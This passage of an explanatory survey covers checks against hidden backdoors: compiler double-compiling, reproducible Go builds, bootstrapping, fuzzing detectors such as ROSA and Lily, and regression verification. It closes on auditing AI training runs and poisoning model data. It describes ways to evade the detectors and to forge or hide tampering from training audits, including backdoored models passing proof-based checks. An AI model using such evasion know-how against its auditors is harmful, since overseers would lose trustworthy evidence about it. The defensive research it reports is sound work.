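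The same reasoning applies when the program is a compiler. Stage1 and the developers' copy of the parent are different files because different compilers made them. But both follow the instructions in sP, so they must produce the same executable when given the same input, sA. Stage1 produces stage2, and the developers' copy produces cA, if nobody has tampered with cA. This holds even if the trusted compiler generates code for a different kind of processor.

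The outputs must agree only where the programming language defines the result. A C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result must print 6 when given 5. When given 2,147,483,648, it may print different answers depending on which correct compiler built it, because standard C does not guarantee that an `int` can hold a number that large. The parent compiler's source must therefore not depend on results that the language does not define when the parent compiles sA.

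Wheeler recommends repeating the original build with the original compiler before trying diverse double-compiling (DDC). If the result differs from the original, the tester has not recreated the original conditions, and DDC would fail too. A matching result is not evidence against a backdoor.

### Thompson's compilers as an example

Cox's clean and infected Unix compilers, of 10,724 and 12,918 bytes, are both supposed to have been built from cc.c, which is also the parent compiler's source. Suppose a tester has a C compiler from elsewhere that accepts this old form of C and doesn't contain Thompson's code. It translates cc.c faithfully into a new compiler, stage1. The size of stage1 is unpredictable, but it compiles cc.c exactly as the clean compiler would.

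| Trusted compiler | Stage1 | Stage2 | Clean compiler under test | Infected compiler under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated and clean | Any size | 10,724 bytes | Match | Mismatch |
| Another infected copy | 12,918 bytes | 12,918 bytes | Mismatch | Match |

On his blog, research!rsc, Cox points out that a match means either that both compilers are clean or that both have the same backdoor. In the second case, the test misses the backdoor in both. A shared backdoor is much less likely if the compilers have independent origins.

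A tester would also need to rebuild more than cc.c, which contains the preprocessor and the code that starts the other parts of the compiler. The parts that generate machine code are separate programs. A backdoor in one of them, in the assembler or in a library could go undetected unless the tester rebuilt those too.

### The assumptions behind the proof

Wheeler wrote his assumptions in first-order logic. The program Prover9 found the proofs, and a separate program, Ivy, checked every step. The main proof shows that if stage2 equals cA, then cA does exactly what sA specifies. Another shows that the two files are always equal if nobody has tampered with the compiler and certain other conditions hold, so a mismatch means at least one of those conditions is false. A short third proof covers the usual case in which an earlier compiler built the parent.

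| Assumption | What could make it false | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted compiler translates sP correctly | A trigger that responds to sP, a bug, or an unsupported language feature | A false match if it adds the same backdoor as the suspect; otherwise a mismatch or a failed build |
| The parent's source describes a compiler that translates sA correctly | A bug or malicious code in sP | The same fault in both files, which can still match |
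| The tester runs both stages and compares the file that users actually run | An intruder on the test machine, or an operating system that displays one file and runs another | A false match |
| The parent gives the same output every time it compiles sA | Timestamps, random numbers, or memory that the program never set | A mismatch without an attack |
| The developers built cA from sA with the stated parent | A backdoor, or wrong records of the source and settings | A mismatch |

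Non-determinism and poor records therefore slow the test but do not make a bad compiler pass it. A bad compiler can pass if the trusted compiler or the test machine is compromised, so the tester's main task is to choose these well.

The trusted compiler can be slow, buggy or even malicious, as long as none of this affects how it compiles sP and sA. The tester can choose the trusted compiler after the attack, repeat the test with several others, or write a small one and keep it secret. These options give the defender an unusual advantage, but the advantage disappears if everyone uses the same two or three compilers.

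### Four demonstrations

Wheeler began with tcc, a small C compiler, and used the much larger GCC as the trusted compiler. The files did not match at first, although nobody had planted anything. A bug in tcc's handling of certain numbers made one copy generate a six-byte form of an instruction where the other generated an equivalent three-byte form. tcc also stored ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte spaces without clearing the last two bytes, which kept whatever was already in memory. After he patched both problems, the files were identical.

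He then tested two compilers for a small version of Lisp. A researcher named Goerigk had written one correctly and deliberately corrupted the other, which recognised a login program and its own source. The two compilers produced the same code for an ordinary program that calculates factorials. Each also reproduced itself from the correct source, so a plain rebuild would not have revealed the corruption.

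Wheeler used an existing Lisp system, CLISP, as the trusted compiler. Stage2 matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one. A listing of the differences showed code that looked for the login program and a stored copy of the compiler's own source, which left little doubt that the corruption was deliberate. This was the only one of the four demonstrations that tested DDC on a self-propagating backdoor, and Wheeler knew in advance that the backdoor was there.

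The last demonstration was on GCC. Wheeler and a colleague had tried to check the copy distributed with Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. Wheeler instead built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and tested it with a compiler from Intel. The Intel compiler could not easily compile several newer versions of GCC.

This comparison also failed at first. GCC recorded the name of the folder he built it in, so he had to use the same name every time. He then found that GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, did not recompile a support library in the second round, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two compilers. When he forced the build to recompile the library, the files matched bit for bit.

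The GCC result shows that DDC can work on a large compiler that people use every day. It does not show that any copy of GCC people had installed was free of backdoors, and Wheeler left the assembler, linker, C library and operating system out of the test.

### Correspondence is not innocence

A compiler that passes DDC can still be harmful, because a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which by default added poorly documented calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. If a compiler's source contains code that adds such calls, the executable will still match, and somebody has to read the source to find that code.

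That reader needs to check sP as well as sA. An attacker could put a self-propagating backdoor in the source of one release and remove it from the next, so anyone who read only the latest source would not find it. Wheeler's dissertation calls this a "pop-up" attack. The safest remedy it gives is to run DDC on every release before anyone uses that release as a compiler.

The trusted compiler may be too slow or limited to replace the old one for normal work. More importantly, users who switched to it would depend on it alone, as they had depended on the old one, whereas with DDC an attacker has to corrupt both compilers.

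Another objection comes from a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Two compilers might likewise share a bug, and Wheeler accepts that DDC could miss it. He replies that two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-propagating backdoor by accident. This is convincing for honest mistakes, but it doesn't address a single attacker who infects both compilers.

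### Go's reproducible toolchain

The developers of the programming language Go get much of the same protection by always building each release with an earlier one, so no release has to compile itself. Go's compiler was written in C up to version 1.4, and later versions are written in Go.

Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, describes compiling the Go toolchain three times. An older version of Go compiles the new source into toolchain1. Toolchain1 compiles the same source into toolchain2, and toolchain2 compiles it again into toolchain3. Toolchain1 and toolchain2 differ because different compilers produced them, but toolchain2 and toolchain3 should be identical.

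Getting them to match took years. One obstacle was that a sorting routine can put items of equal rank in any order, and the routine in the older version of Go sometimes ordered such items differently from the new one, which changed the compiler's output. The developers fixed this by compiling the new version's sorting code into toolchain1.

Since Go 1.21, released in August 2023, the compiled Go toolchain has depended only on its source code. Building it with any suitable earlier version of Go, on any supported operating system and processor, gives the same result. Google builds each release on one Linux machine and one Windows machine, and publishes it only if the archives are identical.

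agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) reports that its author, who doesn't work for Google, had reproduced all 2,672 Go toolchains published since version 1.21.0. He started by compiling Go 1.4.3 with a C compiler, then used 1.4.3 to build 1.17.13 and 1.17.13 to build 1.20.14. He did this with both GCC and Clang, on both Debian and Amazon Linux, and got the same bytes every time.

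Using two C compilers matters because Go 1.4 has to be built with a C compiler, and an infected one could pass a backdoor to later versions of Go. A backdoor would have survived the comparison only if GCC and Clang had both inserted one with the same effect. The comparison is in effect DDC, applied to widely used software. Cox argues that because Go never has to compile itself, there is "no place for a binary-only backdoor to hide". His argument covers Go's own executables if the builder starts from version 1.4, but not the C compiler used to build that version.

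The macOS versions need a looser check because they contain signatures that only Google can create. The verifier removes the signatures before comparing the files, so its users also have to trust the code that removes them. In January 2026, the Go project was still publishing new results from its own checks in its public rebuild report (2026).

### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach, called bootstrapping, is to build a compiler from a program so small that a person can check every byte. Compilers are usually built with an existing compiler, which the documentation of one bootstrapping project, in Debian's *BOOTSTRAP*, compares to the yogurt recipe "add yogurt to milk".

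According to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, more than 22,000 packages in the Linux distribution Guix now grow from a single 357-byte program. The chain has five main steps:

1. The 357-byte program, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its own source is a list of its bytes in this form, with comments.
2. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which leads through several others to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
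3. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which contains a C compiler and an interpreter for the language Scheme.
4. Mes builds a version of tcc, the small compiler that Wheeler tested.
5. With tcc, the builder can compile GCC 2.95.3 and other old GNU tools, and then newer versions.

The hexadecimal tools derive from stage0, a project by Jeremiah Orians. Guix counts hex0 as source, since anyone can delete the comments and convert the digits to get the program. But ahojlm (2023), in *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, objected to the name "full-source", arguing that it should mean a build that depends on nothing except source. Guix's build also depends on the operating system that is already running when hex0 starts.

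That dependency is avoidable. *Diverse double-compilation* (HW42, 2023) quotes an exchange in which Andrius Štikonas explains that the process can begin with a kernel of about 200 bytes and build a full one along the way. This is already automated on ordinary PC processors. The user still has to trust the hardware, its built-in firmware, and whatever loads the first bytes into memory.

Bootstrapping also requires trusting the source code at every step. A malicious line in M2-Planet could infect everything built after it, as an infected compiler would, although a reader could find that line. In a comment on LWN, paulj (2024) objected that the chain depends on very old software and that few people have the skill or time to run it. The chain also has few maintainers. In *GNU Mes 0.27.1 released*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) credits a year's work to four people.

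Developers are still extending and changing the chain. In *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, Nieuwenhuizen (2023) named NixOS as the next distribution to adopt it. Adoption would address the weakness that Malka and colleagues exploited when they infected one of the ready-made programs NixOS starts from. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), a participant argued for eventually removing tcc from the chain. Wheeler lists a January 2026 paper by Laurent Huberdeau on a C toolchain that starts from the Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands. Several independent shells exist, so a builder could repeat the process with more than one.

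DDC and bootstrapping work well together. Developers compiled Mes on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and always got the same Mes compiler. Wheeler knew of no earlier public use of DDC outside his own work. He considers the evidence from the three systems limited because they shared a compiler family, a kernel and a C library, though in different versions.

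### Compilers with a mathematical proof

A proof of correctness addresses a different risk, mistakes in the compiler's own design. CompCert compiles a large part of C, and its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the assembly code it generates means the same as the source. But the proof covers CompCert as written in Coq. An ordinary OCaml compiler produces the executable and could in principle add a backdoor.

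CakeML is a compiler for a language in the ML family. Its developers ran it on its own source inside a theorem prover called HOL4, so their proof of its correctness covers the compiler's machine code as well as its source. Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal descriptions of the language and the processor, and the unproved code that connects a program to the operating system.

Wheeler's dissertation suggests using a compiler that has been proved correct as the trusted one in DDC. Such compilers often lack optimisations that make programs run fast, but this hardly matters if the compiler has only one program to translate. The proof would make accidental errors much less likely, and DDC would extend some of that confidence to the faster compiler people normally use.

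### The hardware underneath

All these methods assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. Thompson warned in 1984 that an attacker could hide a backdoor in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Microcode and firmware are software, so DDC can cover them if the tester has the source, but the processor's circuits are harder to check.

In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a processor backdoor called A2. A single employee at a chip factory could add it, using as little as one extra logic gate, and it responds only to an unlikely sequence of events. Reading the chip's design or all the software that runs on it would not reveal the backdoor.

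Diverse double-compiling could in theory be extended to chips, but this would require a way to tell whether two chips are identical. That is harder than comparing two files because real chips have small harmless defects that could set off false alarms. Chip designers also often lack the legal right to see the full layout of components they buy from other companies. In 2019, researchers reported an X-ray method that might eventually map a whole chip without damaging it. Even then, the result would apply only to the chip examined, because another from the same factory could differ.

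## Testing a new version against the old one

Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling cannot catch a backdoor that is already in the published source. A tester can also use differential testing, which means running a new release and the previous one on the same inputs and looking for differences in behaviour.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using the method on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. McKeeman calls evaluating the result the "ugliest problem in testing", because nobody can say in advance what a complicated program should output. His team fed the same computer-generated programs to several compilers and looked only at cases where the results differed. Two different results could still both be correct, since the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler.

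Comparing two releases of a program is also difficult because legitimate bug fixes and new features change what the program does. A difference between the releases therefore doesn't prove there is a backdoor until someone has ruled out a legitimate reason for it.

Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019), studied how Google's engineers compare new versions of programs with old ones. Hundreds of teams ran a modified program and a trusted earlier version on the same data, usually at least a thousand records. They checked that behaviour meant to stay the same hadn't changed, and that every remaining difference was one they expected or could explain. The engineers liked the method for checking parts of a system they didn't know well, but the tests were often slow and produced many irrelevant or inconsistent differences.

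### Comparing a difference with the stated intention

Some recent tools try to automate the work of explaining differences between versions. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, which asks a language model to write tests for a pull request, runs them on the old and new code, and asks the model whether any difference in the results fits the pull request's description. One change to the Python library scipy was meant only to support more types of array, but it altered the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285, and the developers merged it without noticing. Another change was described as improving numerical precision, so Testora accepted a difference in the last few digits.

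Of the differences that Testora classified as unintended, 58% were unintended, and it recognised 60% of all the unintended differences. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a tool that first lists which behaviour a change should preserve and which it should alter. On 154 pull requests, half of which had broken something, ORION's best F1 score was 0.61, compared with about 0.32 for Testora. F1 combines the two measures in the first sentence, and a perfect tool would score 1.

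These tools look for honest mistakes, but an attacker writes the description as well as the code and can present a suspicious new behaviour as a feature. The tools also run only a few dozen tests per change, and these are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger unless the language model detects it in the code.

### ROSA and its benchmark

Fuzzing can try far more inputs. ROSA, the backdoor detector by Kokkonis and colleagues, uses a fuzzer called AFL++, which makes small random changes to existing inputs and keeps those that reach code the program has not yet run. This makes secret passwords much easier to find. The password "let_me_in" is nine bytes long, so a fuzzer guessing it all at once would have 256⁹ possibilities, or about 5 × 10²¹. AFL++ can split the comparison into nine, one for each byte, and detect each additional correct byte. Trying every value for each byte then takes at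 most 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

An ordinary fuzzer would not report a well-made backdoor, because it looks for crashes and the backdoor doesn't cause one. ROSA instead compares the system calls that different inputs cause within a single version of a program, on the principle that similar inputs should have similar effects. For instance, if sudo behaves differently for one wrong password than for all the others, that password is suspicious.

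ROSA first fuzzes the program for a minute and saves inputs that take different paths through the code. It then fuzzes for hours and compares each new input with the saved input whose path is most similar. If the two use different types of system call, ROSA reports a possible backdoor. Suppose a new input passes through four points in the code and uses the calls `read` and `open`. One saved input passes through two of those points and another through only one, so ROSA compares the new input with the first. If that saved input uses only `open`, ROSA reports the extra `read`.

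The first minute of fuzzing is supposed to be too short for the fuzzer to trigger a backdoor by chance and record its behavior as normal. This happened in about 6% of runs, but it never prevented detection.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, with ten eight-hour runs on each. Seven were real, from four router makers and the PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd attacks, and the other ten were planted for the test. ROSA found all 17, and successful runs took an hour and a half on average. It found the sudo backdoor in every run, after about eight minutes. It found one in a Belkin router only when the researchers supplied starting inputs aimed at web addresses. Counting both sets of Belkin runs, 156 of 180 runs succeeded. In all 24 failures, AFL++ never produced an input that triggered the backdoor.

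The researchers could get only one competing tool to work: Stringer, which searches an executable for suspicious fixed text without running it. Stringer was much faster than ROSA but found only 4 of the 17 backdoors, and left an average of 308 pieces of text to inspect. ROSA left seven inputs, each of which took about two minutes to check.

Some of ROSA's reports were easy to check. In 2010, intruders replaced the release archive of the ProFTPD file server with one that gave administrator access to anyone who sent the command "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ". ROSA's report on this backdoor included that command, along with the system calls that switched to the administrator's account and started a command shell.

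### Lily's two conditions

ROSA is too slow to run on every commit, and it raises several false alarms per program. Lily, a later tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, needs only ten minutes because it has an older version to compare with. It describes each run by the set of system-call types that the program used, and checks an update as follows:

1. It runs the new version on inputs saved while fuzzing earlier versions. The sets of calls that result count as normal.
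2. It fuzzes the new version. An input that produces one of the normal sets is safe.
3. It runs any other input on the old version too. If the old version produces the same set, the update did not cause the behaviour. If not, Lily reports a possible backdoor.

Lily builds its baseline of normal behaviour from the new version, so that legitimate changes don't trigger it. For example, if a release starts writing a log entry in every session, the extra call also appears in the normal sets.

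After an alarm, Lily identifies which changed lines the input ran and which lines made the unusual calls, and shows the reviewer where the two overlap. Lily compares a new release with the package that a Linux distribution shipped before, including its older dependencies, so it can also catch a backdoor that arrived through a dependency.

The vsFTPd backdoor is a good example because its code was plain. "There is no obfuscation," Evans wrote in the alert that Shnurapet relayed. The false archive had a plausible date, though. Participants in a mailing-list discussion hosted by Openwall (2011) found a copy dated 15 February 2011, the day Evans had signed the real release. But its folder had changed on 1 July, and they concluded that the attacker had swapped the files no earlier than 30 June.

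When Lily fuzzes the false release, AFL++ eventually tries a username containing ":)". The program then opens network port 6200, waits for someone to connect and gives them a command shell. None of the saved inputs makes the false release use the same combination of system calls, so the behaviour is atypical. The clean release doesn't use it either when given the same username, so the behaviour is also new. The two releases differ by 1,407 lines in five files, which Lily's report narrows to seven lines in one file, including the line that starts the shell.

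### Detection and false alarms

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs from ROSA's benchmark. They inserted each program's backdoor into one commit. They also inserted the backdoors into the newer version in pairs of releases that Debian and Ubuntu had shipped, 50 pairs in total. Lily detected the backdoor in 233 of 260 runs on commits (90%) and 828 of 1,000 runs on releases (83%).

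To measure false alarms, they ran it on 432 honest commits and on the same 50 pairs of releases without the backdoors. They also tried each of the two conditions alone:

| Condition for an alarm | False alarms on commits | False alarms on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the old version | 902 of 8,640 runs | 581 of 1,000 runs |
| Atypical of the new version | 1,168 of 8,640 runs | 199 of 1,000 runs |
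| Both (Lily) | 17 of 8,640 runs | 43 of 1,000 runs |

Difference alone is a poor test, since it would have blocked honest releases in 58% of runs (first row). When both conditions were required, the false alarm rate was 4.3% for releases and 0.2% for commits. Two updates to libsndfile, an audio library, caused 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases because they triggered Lily in every run. The other 48 updates caused three in 960 runs.

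With a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, a distribution that checked 10,000 honest updates would still get about 430 false alarms. That is far above the rate Grabowski and colleagues thought practical for AI agents searching executables. But Lily's alarms are easier to check, because each comes with an input that reproduces the behaviour and, on average, at most a dozen lines of code.

Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily could have prevented the PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd incidents. This is convincing for vsFTPd, whose backdoor Lily detected in every run, and fairly convincing for the first malicious PHP commit, which it detected in 16 of 20 runs. The claim is too strong for ProFTPD if it refers to a single ten-minute run. The real attacker replaced a release archive, and in release runs Lily detected the backdoor only 34 times out of 80. If each run independently had that chance of success,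 five runs would detect the backdoor about 94% of the time. The extra runs would probably add few false alarms, because most false alarms came from updates that triggered one in every run.

### Code that the fuzzer does not reach

ROSA had already found all 13 of these backdoors, so Lily's detection rates apply to backdoors that a fuzzer can trigger. An attacker can put one in code that the fuzzer doesn't reach. Kokkonis and colleagues measured fuzzing coverage in 337 commits and found that it averaged about 32%, ranging from almost none to full coverage.

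The main cause was the harness, a small program that developers write to pass the fuzzer's inputs to their software. A harness that only loads images, for example, won't test the code that saves them. Lily also did worse on releases of ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile because the harnesses were older. With current harnesses, coverage of most code changes was nearly complete, so this weakness should shrink in projects that keep their harnesses up to date. Better harnesses don't help against a cryptographic check like the one in xz.

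### Payloads with ordinary system calls

Lily also relies on a backdoor's payload showing up in its system calls. Kokkonis and colleagues argue that a program can affect the outside world only through system calls, so any meaningful backdoor must use them. That is true, but the calls don't have to be unusual.

Suppose a program creates encryption keys: it gets random bytes from the operating system, computes a key from them and saves it to a file. An attacker changes the program so that, for one customer, it replaces most of the random bytes with predictable values. The attacker can then guess that customer's key and read their messages. Lily would not detect the change, even if the fuzzer tried the right customer name, because the program makes the same system calls as before.

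A tester could catch this change by giving both versions the same random bytes and comparing the keys, provided the test included that customer. But legitimate updates often change outputs too, so the tester would again have to tell legitimate changes from malicious ones. The ROSA paper excludes mathematical backdoors in cryptographic algorithms from its scope, so this example doesn't contradict its results. Still, a clean report from either tool doesn't rule out such a backdoor.

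Lily caught the hidden password in sudo in all 100 runs. But under its rule, a login with that password would count as normal if the saved inputs already included a legitimate login that used the same types of system call. Lily also ignores the order and details of the calls, so it can't distinguish opening a secret file from opening a settings file. Several backdoors in the benchmark used only types of call that the program already made, and Lily still caught them because the combination was new. Kokkonis and colleagues accept that a backdoor could exactly imitate a normal set of call types, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

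They also considered attackers who interfere with the test itself. A maintainer who can switch off a project's automatic checks could also switch off Lily, so they suggest that the hosting site run it independently. Splitting the backdoor across several commits, as in the PHP attack, did not affect detection. Corrupting the saved inputs was more effective, because Lily then treats the backdoor's behaviour as normal. In a simulation with 100 corrupted inputs, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases.

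A stricter mode discards every saved input on which the two versions behave differently. This restored detection to 90% and 84%, but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases. The researchers recommend using it at random intervals, so that an attacker cannot know which updates it will check.

### Proving that two versions agree

A fuzzer tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, however long it runs. Regression verification tries to prove that two versions agree on all of them. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, describe the basic construction, in which the tester writes a small program that passes the same unspecified input to the old function, f₁, and the new one, f₂, and asserts that the results are equal. A verification tool then tries to prove that the assertion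 can never fail. If it can fail, the tool may produce an input that makes it fail.

A proof that checks the new version against the old one does not require a full description of what the program should do. Because the old version serves as the standard, the proof cannot reveal a backdoor that both versions share.

Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, distinguish three kinds of agreement. Full equivalence requires the two versions to finish on the same inputs and always give the same results. Partial equivalence requires the same results only where the old version finishes. Conditional equivalence requires them only on inputs where the old version already behaved acceptably:

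if f₁ behaves acceptably on x, then f₁(x) = f₂(x)

The tester defines acceptable behavior, such as never reading outside the program's own memory. The new version may do anything on the remaining inputs, which allows bug fixes. Other methods restrict the inputs directly. *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014) lets the tester check equivalence on only certain inputs, and *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) describes earlier work that verifies the input space one part at a time.

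The altered sudo function shows why a proof is attractive. Both versions call the same password-checking routine, so the verification tool can replace it with an unknown function that gives both versions the same answer. The old version returns that answer, and so does the new one unless the password is "let_me_in". A tool that can reason about text would find this exception by working out when the two results could differ, even though only one password in an astronomical number triggers the backdoor.

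The tool may still find a difference that is hidden behind a cryptographic check. If it treats the check as an unknown function, it can analyze what would happen if the check succeeded, without forging a signature.

### Why proofs stop at small programs

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Regression verification tools rely on the two versions being similar and work upwards from the smallest functions. Once a tool called RVT has proved that two versions of a function agree, it replaces both with the same unknown function wherever other code calls them. Similarly, when a function calls itself, RVT assumes that the inner calls agree and proves that the outer ones then do too.

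This method fails when the two versions compute the same result in different ways. If one sums a list from the front and the other from the back, their inner calls never match. Sayedoff and Strichman extended RVT to some functions whose calls are out of sync, but it still can't handle this example.

Sayedoff and Strichman thought regression verification might be usable on large programs for which a full proof of correctness is impractical. Measurements so far are discouraging. Charalambous and colleagues ran their checker on 272 pairs of small C programs and got a result for only 70. The rest ran out of time or caused errors. The checker never reported two different programs as equivalent, and it found nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled equivalent.

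Analysing a function again every time another function calls it takes too much work. Charalambous and colleagues therefore had a language model propose a short contract for the old function, stating only what its callers rely on. The checker proves that the old function obeys the contract before using it, so a wrong guess by the model cannot produce a false proof. With contracts from Claude Opus 4.8, the number of verdicts rose to 105. Of the 35 new verdicts, 26 were false alarms and nine correctly identified programs that differed. The contracts added no proofs of equivalence, which a maintainer would need to approve an update.

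When two versions differ, a tool can sometimes calculate how many inputs the change affects. In *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026) found that one Linux security fix changed the result for 56 of 2³² possible inputs, while another changed it for 87.5%. They suggest testing changes that affect a large share of inputs more thoroughly. This share would be misleading for backdoors, since the one in sudo affects almost no inputs. The exact condition the tool reports for when the results differ is more useful, because a reviewer can ask why the program should treat those inputs differently.

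Sarker and colleagues worked on extracts of 8 to 64 lines. The sudo releases in Lily's test differed by an average of 323,448 lines.

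## Whether a model can be rebuilt and checked like a program

Most of the checks described so far need source code that people can read, or a build that others can repeat. A trained AI model is harder to read and rebuild than an ordinary program. A large model has billions of weights, also called parameters, and nobody writes them by hand. A training program starts with random or existing weights and changes them slightly at each step to fit another batch of examples.

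### The source of a trained model

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), lists what a verifier needs: a trusted hash of the starting weights, the training data and the training settings. The verifier also needs the training code and the random numbers that set the order of the examples. Together these correspond to a program's source, and the training run corresponds to the build. The build environment includes the software versions and the type and number of processors.

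The starting weights are the problematic item on this list because they come from an earlier training run. Like a precompiled compiler, they can pass a hidden backdoor to everything built from them, and repeating the fine-tuning exactly would reproduce it.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI calculations, split long sums into parts, and different types of GPU split them differently.

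In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) fixed the software version and the random numbers and turned on every setting meant to make training repeatable. They got the same weights each time they trained on one type of GPU, but a different model when they used another type.

Running a finished model, known as inference, also gives varying results. Thinking Machines Lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

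The lab found that a model's answer depends on how busy the server is. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the usual inference routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel units finish their work, but these routines don't depend on that order.

The lab rewrote three kinds of routine so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This made inference slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, a program for serving models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object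 in *LLM-42* that such routines slow every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers.

Even with batch invariance, a model can give different responses on different machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs can also change a model's responses. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) found that different batching alone changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's open-ended chat responses. A tester who compares two models therefore has to run both in the same environment or allow for some differences that the models themselves didn't cause.

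### Checking a training run

Srivastava and her co-authors found a way for an auditor to reproduce a trainer's weights exactly on a different GPU. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. This removes most differences between GPUs, but two results on either side of a rounding boundary still round to different values. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. If the final weights still differ, the two sides compare hashes of saved weights to find the first step where they diverged.

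The method worked on three types of Nvidia GPU, but only for small models, and the auditor has to repeat the whole run. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had proposed a cheaper check. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and the verifier repeats only some of the stretches between them. If W is the trainer's next checkpoint and W′ is the verifier's result, the verifier accepts the stretch when

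distance(W, W′) < δ

The tolerance δ allows for numerical differences between honest runs, but it also makes forgery possible. A forger who has only the final weights can invent a series of checkpoints that lie very close together and supply data that barely move the weights. The verifier's result then stays within δ of the next false checkpoint. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) noted that a verifier can stop this attack by checking shorter stretches of training. They also demonstrated forgeries that needed less computation and worked across different settings, and concluded that nobody could make the scheme provably robust without a better theory of how training behaves.

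A newer scheme, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), compares gradients, the changes to the weights computed from each batch. It sets its tolerance from how much gradients differed between honest runs on ten types of GPU. It checks the whole distribution of differences, because a single overall distance can hide tampering with a few weights. With checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, an attacker who stayed within the tolerance could change every targeted answer of a Qwen model under a distance check like the one above, but none under OVIG.

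OVIG misses changes that don't show up in the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the optimizer's state, the running totals that some training methods carry from one step to the next. It also checks only a sample of the training intervals. In a run of a million steps with checkpoints every 2,000, a 5% audit opens 25 of 500 intervals, so a provider who tampers with one has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that the provider loses if caught. This may deter a contractor who wants to save money, but not the foreign agent Karger and Schell had in mind.

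In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's machines record every update as it happens. Each entry contains hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, and a signature links it to the previous entry. The system also repeats a random 1% of updates. If a trainer slips undeclared data into 250 separate updates, the chance that none of them is repeated is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, but it rises to about 90% if the same data fit into ten updates.

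| Scheme | Share of training repeated | Largest model tested | Extra computing | Whom or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | All of it, if someone objects | 117 million parameters | 20–40% more time for the trainer, plus the auditor's run | At least one honest auditor |
| OVIG | 5% in the main cost estimate | 4 billion parameters, only some of them trained | 14.3% | A majority of the auditing committee |
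| Training Witnesses | 1% | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time | A disguised program on the trainer's own machine |

The last entry in the table is a serious assumption, because the trainer controls the machine and can freely study the program. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this assumption by proving cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the weights or the data. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving inference. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images.

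Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this overhead by instead proving that the finished model reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the covered operations took 131 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes such a proof as evidence about a property of training, separate from proofs that each step was correct. A model with a conditional backdoor could reach the same score with a valid proof unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

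### Poison in the declared data

Even a perfect rebuild shows only that the weights came from the stated data and training process. If the training data contain a backdoor, every faithful rebuild will reproduce it. Attackers can plant a backdoor in the data without breaking into anything, because developers collect much of their data from the public web.

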